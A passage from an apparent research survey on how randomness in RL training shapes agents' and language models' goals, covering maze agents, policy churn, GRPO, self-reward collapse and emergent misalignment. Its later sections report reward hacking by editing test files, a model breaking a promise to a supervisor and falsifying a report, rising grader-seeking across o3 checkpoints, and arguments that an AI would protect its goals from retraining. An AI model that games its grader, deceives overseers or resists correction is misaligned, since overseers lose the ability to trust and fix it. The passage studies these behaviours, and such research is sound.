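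Finally, the researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three color grids, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. Two agents had no preference between white and yellow lines, apparently because they ignored blue.

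A search through so many agents and tests is bound to find something unusual. One agent's colour preferences seemed circular, but they were all so close to 50% that the researchers attributed this to statistical error. A strong preference measured over 1,000 mazes is much harder to attribute to chance. Developers who trained only 100 agents would have about an 82% chance of never seeing a type of agent that occurs once in 512.

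### One seed, several causes

The seed in these experiments affected exploration, because a PPO agent draws each action at random from its policy. But the seed also set the initial weights and the training mazes, which would have led to different actions even if the random draws had stayed the same. So although the thousand agents varied from run to run, exploration may not have caused any of that variation.

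This way of setting seeds is common. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives sample code in which one function passes the same number to every random generator in the program. That makes a run easier to repeat, but changing the number changes the output of every generator at once.

To separate the causes, an experimenter would give each source of chance its own seed. Ten sets of initial weights, ten sets of mazes and ten seeds for the action draws make 1,000 combinations. At 40 minutes each, training one agent per combination would take one processor about 28 days. If agents with the same initial weights and mazes still developed different preferences, the action draws alone could produce the variation. If they developed the same preferences, the cause would lie in the initial weights or the mazes.

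The experimenter should also vary the amount of exploration. Langosco and colleagues used a single setting for the entropy bonus, 0.01, so their results don't show whether agents that explore more also differ more in their goals. The experimenter could also usefully compare algorithms with different committal rates, which measure how fast a learner stops trying alternatives.

In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) tested how different sources of chance affect game scores. They wrote a program that learned the Atari game Breakout the same way every time, with identical final weights. Then they varied one source of chance at a time and held the others fixed. The sources were exploratory actions, initial weights, the choice of remembered moves for each update, randomness in the game, and small irregularities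 in the graphics processor's arithmetic. They trained five networks for each source and tested them with exploration switched off.

In one experiment, a single source of randomness could substantially change how well the agents played. The proposed explanation is that a small early difference changes what the agent does, which changes what it learns from, which changes what it does next. With only five networks per source, the true spread in scores could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured spread, so the experiment can't reliably rank the sources by their effect.

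The cascade also makes a positive result harder to interpret. If almost any disturbance can change the course of training, changing the random draws that select actions will do so too, even if exploration plays no special part. An experiment on goals would need a comparison group disturbed only by something trivial, such as small differences in the processor's arithmetic. Exploration would matter in its own right if it made the agents' preferences vary more than they did in that group.

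In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) trained pairs of agents to control simulated robots from images. The two agents in a pair had the same initial weights and the same first batch of random experience, but everything after that varied independently. Their scores were barely correlated, so neither the initial weights nor the first batch determined the outcome. This fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that changing one weight early in training can make two otherwise identical runs diverge. Later exploration could still have contributed to the differences in scores, because the agents kept adding random noise to their actions.

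### Exploration without random actions

An agent that never acts at random may still explore. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied agents that estimate the value of each action and normally take the one with the highest estimate. In Atari games, a single learning update changed the top-rated action in about 10% of situations. The researchers had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, and the median guess was 1,000. Over a typical training run of ten million updates, the top-rated action in an average situation changes about a million times.

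This churn takes the agent to many parts of the game. Schaul and colleagues switched off random actions after the first 2% of training, and in many games the agents still learned well. They then also removed most of the churn from the agents' behaviour by having them act on an old copy of the network, refreshed only every 120,000 frames. With both changes in place, performance collapsed in most games.

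Churn probably produces a different kind of exploration from epsilon-greedy choice. In epsilon-greedy choice, the agent's next deliberate step often undoes a random one, but a changed network can send the agent on a consistent detour for several steps, which makes its behaviour look more purposeful.

Schaul and colleagues attribute churn to the combination of noisy updates and shared weights. A neural network uses the same weights in every situation, so an update based on 32 remembered moves can change its estimates everywhere. Churn dropped sharply when they restricted learning to a linear function on top of fixed features. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) adds that changes in the estimated values cause changes in the policy, and vice versa, from one update to the next.

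Most of this churn doesn't affect the score. In Pong, each update still changed the action the agent rated best in about 5% of situations after performance had stopped improving. Many of the changes are harmless, such as going up and then left instead of left and then up. But if two targets earn the same reward, churn could move an agent from one to the other without affecting its score. Schaul and colleagues recorded actions and scores rather than targets, so we can't tell from their data whether this happens.

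Churn also complicates the experiment with separate seeds. It keeps the agent exploring even when ε is zero, and the seed that selects remembered moves for each update affects where the agent goes next. An experimenter who varied only the seed for random actions would miss this part of exploration. Having the agents act on a copy of the network that is refreshed less often would help to measure it.

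### Noise that prepares a sudden change

Noise in learning can also have effects that stay hidden until circumstances change. In *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024) compared 99 people with 99 very small networks. The people judged which way a cloud of coloured dots was moving, and the networks received two numbers representing motion and colour. At first, only motion predicted the right answer. Later, without any announcement, colour also began to predict it and was much easier to use.

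About half of the people (49 of 99) abruptly began to do better on the hardest trials, as if they had discovered the colour rule. So did 46 of the networks, although the networks learned by small steps throughout. The delay before this improvement varied widely in both groups and averaged 130 trials for people and 175 for networks.

Each network multiplied each input by a weight w and a gate g:

$$\hat y = \mathrm{sign}(g_m w_m x_m + g_c w_c x_c + \eta)$$

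The subscripts m and c stand for motion and colour, and η is noise in the output. Training included a penalty that pushed the gates towards zero unless they were useful. While colour was irrelevant, its gate stayed near zero, but noise in the updates still moved the colour weight up or down. These changes had no visible effect because the weight was multiplied by the near-zero gate.

When colour became useful, networks whose colour weight had drifted to a larger size opened their gates faster. The average size of this weight when the rule changed was 1.2 in the networks that later switched abruptly and 0.4 in the others. Löwe and colleagues then gave a new set of networks the larger weight, and the share that switched abruptly rose from 46% to 71%.

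No network switched abruptly without noise in the updates, but all of them did with enough noise. Noise in the weights and gates for colour mattered far more than noise in those for motion.

This is unusually direct evidence that chance during learning can leave a hidden difference that later changes behaviour. It isn't evidence of a new goal, because a network that used colour still gave the same answers to the same question. The networks also learned from correct answers rather than by exploring for reward. The pattern depended on the type of penalty. With a different penalty or none, the networks generally learned to use colour sooner, without the wide spread in timing.

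### Agents drawn to noise

Randomness in the surroundings can give an agent an unwanted target too. Many curiosity bonuses reward an agent for seeing things it failed to predict, which normally sends it to unfamiliar places. A television showing random static defeats this kind of bonus. If each pixel is black or white with equal probability, coded as 0 and 1, the best prediction is one half and the squared error is always one quarter. The error for an ordinary room falls towards zero as the agent learns the room, so eventually the static earns the agent a larger bonus than anything else. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem.

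*CIG* (2026) describes tests in which the agent has an action that refreshes the static. The agent controls when the picture changes but not what appears, so it can always produce another surprise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes the problem as unsolved and proposes rewarding the agent for improving its predictions instead. The agent would then get no reward for watching static, because practice doesn't make static more predictable.

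Different curiosity rewards also produce different habits. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) compared three internal rewards in agents that received no external reward for most of their training. The table describes agents that had to learn their own internal representation of a small grid world.

| Reward for | Meaning | Habit |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Reaching rarely seen situations | Moving between a few places, because small changes in the internal picture counted as new |
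| Information gain | Seeing outcomes that change the agent's predictions | Fixating on walls that moved at random |
| Empowerment | Having reliable control over what happens next | Staying in a safe area if the world was predictable, and roaming if it wasn't |

An agent rewarded for information gain should in theory ignore noise it can't learn to predict, but these agents failed to distinguish such noise from things they hadn't learned yet. Simpler agents with a fixed picture of the world had a similar problem with slippery ice. Among them, those rewarded for information gain discovered the most, but often slid into lava while trying to predict where they would end up.

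An agent that keeps returning to random walls or static is competently pursuing something its designers didn't want. But the agent's bonus rewards this behavior, and other agents with the same bonus would probably do the same whatever their seed. The trap is therefore a poor example of chance giving an agent a goal that nobody could foresee.

To show that the agent had acquired a lasting goal, researchers would have to remove the bonus and see whether the agent still sought out the noise. Mantiuk and colleagues moved their agents to new environments with only outside rewards. Agents trained for novelty or information gain did better in predictable worlds, and those trained for empowerment did better in unpredictable ones. So the earlier reward affected later performance, but the researchers didn't report whether the old habits persisted.

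### Failures that resemble a different goal

Random seeds often change how well an agent performs without changing what it pursues. In Bjorck and colleagues' walking task, most of the variation in score came from a few runs that never learned to walk. The numbers inside their networks had grown so large that the agents kept making extreme movements and almost stopped learning. Limiting those numbers, along with a few other changes, cut the average spread in scores across 21 tasks to less than a third without lowering the scores.

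Other failures look more like pursuit of a competing goal. Dash (2026, *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*) trained 20 agents that differed only in random seed on an 8-by-8 grid. Each agent was told which square to reach and got a reward only on arrival. With exploration switched off, the agents' success rates averaged 0.44 and ranged from 0.26 to 0.67.

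Both the agent and the grid were deterministic during these tests, so Dash could trace the path from every square. Each path ended at the goal, got stuck elsewhere or looped forever. Across all versions of the experiment, a single wrong destination dominated in 54% of cases, and paths from an average of 73% of the squares led to it. One agent reached a certain square from everywhere on the grid but rarely reached a square diagonally next to it.

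Incompetence is a better explanation than a rival goal when one of these agents ends up in the same wrong place from most of the grid. The agents were failing at the task they had trained on, often even when they were next to the goal square, and the wrong place could be a square where the agent pushed against a wall forever. In the main version, Dash flagged a goal square as a likely failure if the agent would step into it from no more than half of the neighbouring squares. This rule caught 93% of the goal squares with low success, and 92% of those it flagged had low success.

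Langosco and colleagues made this kind of judgement by calculation on a 20-by-20 grid, using their comparison between an agent with a target and a fixed program without one. They calculated a 0.9999 probability of having a target for an agent that went efficiently to the place where its goal used to be, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and wandered at random when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, and its result depends on which targets and reactions the researchers consider likely beforehand.

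Even a competent agent can seem to change its goal while it is still exploring. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses an agent that receives a single target and no reward. The agent heads for places that resemble the target in its internal representation of the world. When it doesn't find the target there, learning makes those places resemble the target less, and the agent tries somewhere else. An observer would see it head for one place after another, although its instructions never change. Once it has found the target, it returns there consistently.

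## Experiments on language models during reinforcement learning

A language model explores by answering the same question several times. It writes each answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so two answers to the same question can use quite different approaches. A grader then scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests on the model's code or compares its final answer with a known one.

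### Learning from a handful of samples

A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the answers to one question with each other. The update for answer j depends on its advantage:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \bar r}{s}$$

Here r is the answer's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward, used as the baseline, and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The table shows the advantages in a group of eight answers when each reward is either 1 or 0.

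| Rewarded answers | Advantage of each rewarded answer | Advantage of each other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | none to update | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | none to update |

When only one of the eight answers succeeds, it gets 2.65 times the weight that each success gets when half of them succeed, so a single lucky sample can matter a good deal. But if all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that question.

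Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, to decide whether to speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. In about 15 of every 16 groups of sampled answers, all the answers earned the same reward, which made the group uninformative. In some of these groups, the model was confidently wrong every time. The researchers raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.0, doubled the group size to 16 and trained for longer. Only about 3 groups in 16 were then uninformative, but the model did no better on new conversations.

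The original runs sampled eight answers to each of 16 questions, 150 times over, for a total of 19,200 answers per run. A behaviour that turns up once in every 10,000 answers would appear about twice per run on average, but 15% of runs would never produce it. If it turned up once in a million answers, only about 2% of runs would produce it. If the grader rewards such a behaviour, two runs of the same procedure could end up differing because one sampled it early and the other never did.

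Training can't directly reinforce an answer that the model never gives. It can still make such an answer more likely, because the network uses the same weights for every question. For example, rewarding polite answers in English might make the model more polite in French.

### Where the variety goes

How much a model can explore depends on how varied its answers are when reinforcement learning begins. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked this variety across the training stages of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage. They collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks, from mathematics to story-writing, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

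The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both were trained in three stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The second was direct preference optimization (DPO), in which it learns to favour the better of two answers. The last was reinforcement learning. A third line of models, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the changes in variety as a percentage of the base model's variety.

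| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

On average, reinforcement learning removed very little variety, even though the Think models were trained without a KL-divergence penalty to keep them near their starting point. Imitation caused most of the decline in variety. The Think models had learned from about 2.3 million worked answers written by only two other models, while the Instruct models' examples came from more sources. Karouzos and colleagues link the models' unequal declines in variety to this difference in data. The comparison is confounded, though, because the Instruct line began from the fine-tuned Think model and then regained some of the variety that model had lost.

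There were also exceptions to the averages. On a set of school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's variety in the Instruct line, apparently because the reward led the model to rely mostly on one correct method.

Some of the drop in variety is harmless, because a better model gives fewer wrong answers and wrong answers differ in many ways. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety again using only correct answers. They found that 38% of the drop remained on a Python programming benchmark and 83% on a test of following instructions.

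If imitation training leaves a model almost never using an approach, later reinforcement learning can rarely reward it. That should mean fewer accidents at that stage. But two models trained the same way may still differ from each other even if each one's answers are all alike, just as Pólya's urns can start with the same contents and settle at different proportions. The Olmo comparison used one model per stage, so it can't show whether a second training run would have narrowed towards the same answers.

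### Three seeds and two signs

Mendi and Bent trained three copies of their model, each with a different seed, using the reward that counted only correct decisions. They measured how much each copy's decisions depended on its written reasoning. In one test they cut the reasoning off halfway, and in another they replaced all of it with neutral filler of the same length. Before training, the filler changed 40.3% of the model's decisions and the cut changed 27.7%. The difference of 12.6 percentage points indicates how much the content of the first half helped keep the decision the same.

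| Reward during training | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +4.6 | −7.0 | +11.0 |
| Correct decisions, plus a bonus for depending on the reasoning | +8.0 | +11.0 | +6.3 |

With the second seed and the simpler reward, half of the model's own reasoning disturbed its decisions more than filler did. Every result in the table was statistically significant when tested across conversations, so a team that had trained only that copy could have confidently reported a result with the opposite sign. The two rewards differ by 5.6 points on average, while the three runs in the first row span 18 points. Mendi and Bent conclude that researchers comparing rewards should count training runs, not test questions, as independent observations.

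The experiment did not separate the random factors that a new seed changed, so exploration may explain all of this variation or hardly any. It also didn't show a change of goal. All three copies in the first row were learning to make the same decision correctly, and the experiment measured how they reached it.

### When sampling luck decides the outcome

The cause is clearer in training where the model supplies its own reward. The model answers a question several times, treats the majority answer as correct, and reinforces the answers that match it. If it answers "yes" 60% of the time and samples three answers, "yes" is the majority answer about 65% of the time, so training tends to make "yes" more likely whether or not it is right.

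Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains why such training often ends with a model giving the same answer to everything. If each question were independent, its answer would drift towards whichever option was ahead at the start. But the questions share weights, so a push towards "yes" on one also pushes the others. In Ding's model, with three samples per question, this common push grows while the probabilities are between about 21% and 79%, and fades once they move outside that range. Adding questions makes each one settle more slowly, which gives the common push more time to grow.

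In simulations of this model with one particular setting, collapse became more likely than not above about 536 questions. At 584 questions, Ding compared four runs that differed only in sampling noise, meaning which answers the learner drew and which questions appeared together. Some runs collapsed and others didn't. Chance determined whether a run collapsed within roughly the first 100 passes through the questions.

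Ding then trained a small Transformer, the type of network that language models use, to identify which of two groups of digits had the larger sum. The table shows how many runs out of 42 collapsed.

| Starting network | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% accurate | 29 | 34 | 37 |
| 89% accurate | 17 | 35 | 38 |

The 42 runs in each cell cover seven training-set sizes with six seeds each, so a failure rate of 17 out of 42 is pooled across sizes. In the upper left cell, for example, none of the six runs with 16 problems collapsed, while all six did at each size from 512 problems upwards. Runs with the same training-set size started from the same network and used the same problems, so only the sampled answers and the make-up of the batches varied randomly between them.

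A higher temperature led to more collapses here, although more randomness usually keeps a learner from settling too early. The higher temperature made the network's answers less certain, which put more problems into the range where a shared push grows. The random answers also determined the reward, so nothing outside the model corrected a vote that went wrong by chance.

To test this explanation, Ding redesigned the network so that no push could move all its answers in the same direction. None of the 168 runs with that design collapsed. When Ding restored a strong common push, 335 of 336 runs collapsed.

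A large enough entropy bonus for keeping "yes" and "no" balanced across problems prevented collapse, but accuracy still fell to chance. Seven of eight runs collapsed without the bonus, and none of 24 did with a large enough one. Those networks instead learned another arbitrary behavior. Their answers were confident and evenly balanced, but followed a rule that matched no simple feature of the digits more than 58% of the time.

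These networks changed their pattern of answers but did not acquire a goal, because a network that answers "yes" to everything isn't steering towards an outcome in varied situations. The simulations do show that sampling noise alone can make identical runs diverge permanently if feedback amplifies an early lead. Ding has not tested the theory on a pretrained language model, and an outside grader with the right answers would remove much of that feedback.

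### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is closer to a change of goal. A model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, starts to give harmful or power-seeking answers on unrelated subjects. Most of these experiments use supervised fine-tuning, so the model isn't exploring, but the order of its training examples and other details can still vary randomly.

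In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code, using two seeds. They rated the models' completions of 240 neutral sentences from 0 to 10. Two models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, three with only one, and seven showed no effect. The table gives the drop in rating for the five affected models.

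| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The misalignment doesn't look purely random, even though three of the five models showed a significant effect on only one seed. Every model moved in the same direction on both seeds, and an effect that is significant on one seed and narrowly misses significance on the other may be nearly the same size on both. Seed 200 also gave the larger drop in all five models, which would be a little surprising if chance had acted on each model separately. Perhaps the seed gave them all the same order of examples. Model size was a better guide than chance, since the two models affected on both seeds each have more than 200 billion parameters.

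Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for alternative outcomes more directly. They trained one model on risky financial advice many times, varying how the learning rate rose and fell, to see whether some runs would learn the advice equally well but stay better aligned elsewhere. No such run stood out. Differences between runs also shrank as the researchers collected more test answers, so a small test would have exaggerated the role of chance. These results count against the idea that broad misalignment is an accident of the training path. However, the study covers only one model and one dataset, and the researchers varied the learning-rate schedule but not the random seed.

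*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that seemingly minor properties of the training data could determine whether misalignment appeared or went away. These properties aren't noise in the sense used here, because anyone with the data could in principle examine them. But a developer who doesn't know which properties matter would find the result about as hard to predict as a random one.

### How a shortcut spreads

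In reinforcement learning, the model can find the narrow bad example itself. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, as when a model asked to fix a program edits the tests so that they pass. If the exploit is rare at first, whether the model finds it depends on luck in sampling, but once the model finds it, reward makes it common.

An exploit that a model discovers in one task can affect its behaviour far beyond that task. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) studied this in the kind of training used for real products. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites that study as evidence that training on open reward hacking increases misaligned behaviour in situations unlike the training tasks. However, Schreiber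 and Goldstein describe work by Taylor and colleagues in which fine-tuning on reward hacking caused broad misalignment in some models but little or none in two from the Qwen3 family.

One explanation for the spread is that the model learns to pursue whatever its grader rewards, and the exploit is only one way of doing so. To test this, Højmark and colleagues fine-tune two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader favours one way of writing a Python list and users favour another. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Neither set shows an AI acting on the information. The model is reward-seeking to the extent that the copies then write code in the style attributed to the grader rather than the one attributed to users.

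The researchers used documents because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test. To check the method, they trained models to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please. It was less reliable for the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

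The next experiment tested two models that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning on coding problems. Both had learned to pass the tests by editing the test files. The table shows by how many percentage points the grader's supposed preference shifted the models' coding style.

| Model | Before reward-hacking training | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

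The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the training had taught these models something more general than the trick. Redwood's researchers had independently noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster. There was only one hacking version of each model, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from luck in training.

Luck in sampling may therefore affect whether and when a model discovers an exploit, after which the reward may systematically reinforce a general habit of pleasing the grader. Testing this would require many training runs that differ only in their sampled answers, with a record of when the model first used the exploit in each run.

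### A common pull towards the grader

Reward hacking may not be necessary for this habit to develop. Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four successive checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The grader's preferences conflicted with those of users and OpenAI's leadership, and with an invented European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence on the model grew relative to all three during training. The relative influence of the other three changed little, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to any authority it read about. The increase was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed in the other two.

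A more serious test made the model choose between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its work only by using that tool. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing by any means and a leadership that demands honesty, while the other copy's documents reversed these priorities. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

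| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

At the early checkpoint, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing, and by the late checkpoint they were 68 times as high. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

This is evidence that chance alone doesn't determine what these models pursue. If it did, there would be no reason for the grader to gain on everyone else. Pleasing the grader earns reward in almost every environment, so the grader's gain fits van der Weij and colleagues' prediction about varied training. Researchers had also predicted reward-seeking well before these experiments.

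Højmark and colleagues stress that the trend comes from a single run. A quantity drifting at random would rise at three successive steps one time in eight, so an upward trend across four checkpoints would be weak evidence by itself. The contrast between the grader and the other authorities is more convincing. A post by OpenAI describes elaborate reasoning about tests and training towards the end of capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, but its examples come from the same o3 run, so they aren't independent confirmation.

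Models from another developer provide better support. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check, and that Claude Fable 5 came to represent easily exploited environments differently from others. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. A tendency that appears in different companies' models is unlikely to be an accident of one seed. Chance could still affect how strong it becomes in a given run, but nobody has yet repeated a run like o3's with several seeds to find out.

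### Could an accidental goal protect itself?

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, gave a reason why even long training might not correct an accidental goal. An agent judges its plans by its current goals. If it expects someone to replace those goals, it should also expect to stop working towards them, which is a bad outcome by its current standards. It therefore has a reason to prevent the change. Omohundro thought that sufficiently advanced systems would have this tendency unless their designers counteracted it, except for some unusual systems that would want to change their own goals.

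The argument for goal preservation doesn't depend on where the goal came from. An agent that began to pursue a goal because of a lucky sample would have as much reason to preserve it as an agent whose designers chose its goal. The argument requires that the agent have a persistent goal, foresee changes to it, and have some way to affect those changes. A maze agent that prefers green lines can't foresee how training might change its goal because it has no knowledge of training.

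The post *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* suggests that models in recent incidents could explain the consequences of an action without those consequences influencing what they did. It also says that models sometimes act with their effect on later checkpoints in mind, and in some cases describe those checkpoints as future versions of themselves.

Such reasoning would supply the foresight that Omohundro's argument requires, and could in principle preserve a bad goal as well as a good one. To show that the reasoning preserves goals, researchers would have to find that a goal survives training better in models that reason this way than in otherwise similar models that don't.

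A model can influence its own reinforcement learning because it writes the answers it will learn from. It could avoid giving answers that would change it. It could also give the answers the grader rewards while keeping some other aim for situations without a grader. The second strategy would look like ordinary reward-seeking, and Højmark and colleagues say that their definition doesn't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect something else. As long as both earn full reward, the reward doesn't favour either.

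A goal can also survive training without any effort by the model. If a model pursues one of two goals in 99% of its answers, all eight answers in a group will pursue that goal 92% of the time, leaving GRPO no answer with the other goal for comparison. At 99.9%, this happens in 99% of groups. Even when the other goal does appear, GRPO doesn't favor it if it earns the same reward. The persistence of an odd preference through training is therefore not enough to show that the model defended it.

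Some experiments suggest that bad behaviour isn't always hard to train away. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. The models in *An Emergent Mirage* switched repeatedly between misaligned and aligned behaviour as their training data changed. However, both results come from supervised fine-tuning, where the trainer supplies the answers and the model can't protect a goal by choosing what to say.

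## Repeated runs of trained language models

A language model's weights stay fixed after training, so two runs of the same task can differ only because of what happens during the runs. Each token the model samples joins the context, the text it reads before choosing the next token. If the model is an agent, meaning it acts by calling tools such as a web browser or a code editor, the results of its actions join the context too.

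### How one sampled step can redirect a task

Suppose an agent has to find out why a website is slow. It has a 55% chance of checking the database first and a 45% chance of checking the network. If it starts with the database, it reads the logs, finds an inefficient query and starts rewriting it. Twenty steps later, its context is full of database work, and it may have almost no chance of checking the network. Another copy could spend the whole session on the network. Neither copy's weights have changed, and if someone deletes the context, both return to the original 55% and 45% chances. A lower temperature would make the first choice more predictable, but one odd line in a log could still change what the agent investigates.

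The effect on a long task depends on whether the agent can recover. If it has a 1% chance of going off task at each step and never returns, 63% of runs will be off task after 100 steps. If an agent that is off task has a 20% chance of returning at each step, only about 5% of runs will be off task at any one time.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop it rarely escaped. These collapses weren't clearly linked to the context filling up, so a shortage of memory doesn't seem to explain them. An experimenter could test whether one unlucky step starts a collapse by saving the context at several points beforehand and running the model many times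 from each.

### Random errors and consistent errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), real software problems (SWE-bench), and safety questions, such as whether the model would accept changes to its objectives. The team generally collected at least 30 answers to each question.

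They divided the error into bias, which is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance, which is how much individual runs scatter around that average. Suppose the model's code passes a particular software test in a fraction p of runs. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared error is 1 − p, and it splits like this:

$$\underbrace{1-p}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

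The team's main measure, error-incoherence, is the variance divided by the error.

| Pass rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |

For a set of tests, the team divided the total variance by the total error. For multiple-choice questions, they used a similar split based on KL divergence.

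Error-incoherence rose in every setting with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. To check that this wasn't just because harder questions take longer, Hägele and colleagues divided the runs on each question into a shorter and a longer half. Errors in the longer half were much more incoherent, although the two halves were about equally accurate. Open-ended answers to the safety questions also varied more when the reasoning was longer. Sonnet 4 gave a different reply to a question about disconnection nearly every time.

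A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced it more, because the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers while the bias stayed the same. Agents can rarely average attempts this way, since they usually can't undo an action and try again.

In Qwen3 models, error-incoherence fell with model size on easy questions but rose on the hardest ones, although the rise was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks were trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. In an earlier survey, people judged more intelligent animals, organisations and machines to be less coherent.

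Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. If they are right, chance will more often cause an AI to blunder than give it an odd goal that it pursues competently.

### Disputes over the measure

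Critics objected that error-incoherence, as a share of the error, doesn't show how much error there is. In the table, the model that passes 90% of the time has the same variance as the one that passes 10% of the time and a ninth of the error, so its error-incoherence is nine times as high. A broken program that always prints the same wrong answer would have an error-incoherence of zero and count as perfectly coherent. The team accepted the point about the broken program, but replied that they wanted to know what the remaining failures look like, not how many there are. They argued that developers already work hard to reduce the total error but don't put comparable effort into changing its make-up.

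Critics also thought that task difficulty might explain the link with length, since models reason longer on harder questions and make more mistakes on them. Comparing runs of the same question partly addresses this. However, a long chain of reasoning may support more of the possible answers than a short one, which would be a property of the question and not of the model. Confusion could also cause the length, if a model that happens to get confused early then reasons for longer.

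Inconsistent answers also don't imply inconsistent goals. A weak chess player makes different mistakes in every game while trying to win all of them, and a good poker player varies her play on purpose. A model can also repeat an error without having the wrong goal. A small model that always misses the same science question probably just doesn't know the answer.

Critics added that a model with a hidden goal could behave well in tests and still be dangerous. The team replied that such a model would count as biased, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers didn't want. But it would count as biased only on a test that gave it an occasion to act on its goal, and a multiple-choice question about chemistry doesn't. The team also argued that measured trends predict the behaviour of future systems better than thought experiments do. That may be so, but only if the right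 quantity is measured, and these experiments mostly measured mistakes on tasks with a known answer.

Hägele and colleagues conceded that their wording had caused confusion. In the conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI*, they called the measure "incoherence". In a revised blog post, they call it "error incoherence" and describe its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. They still regard the link with length as their most robust finding.

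### A second look at the data, and newer models

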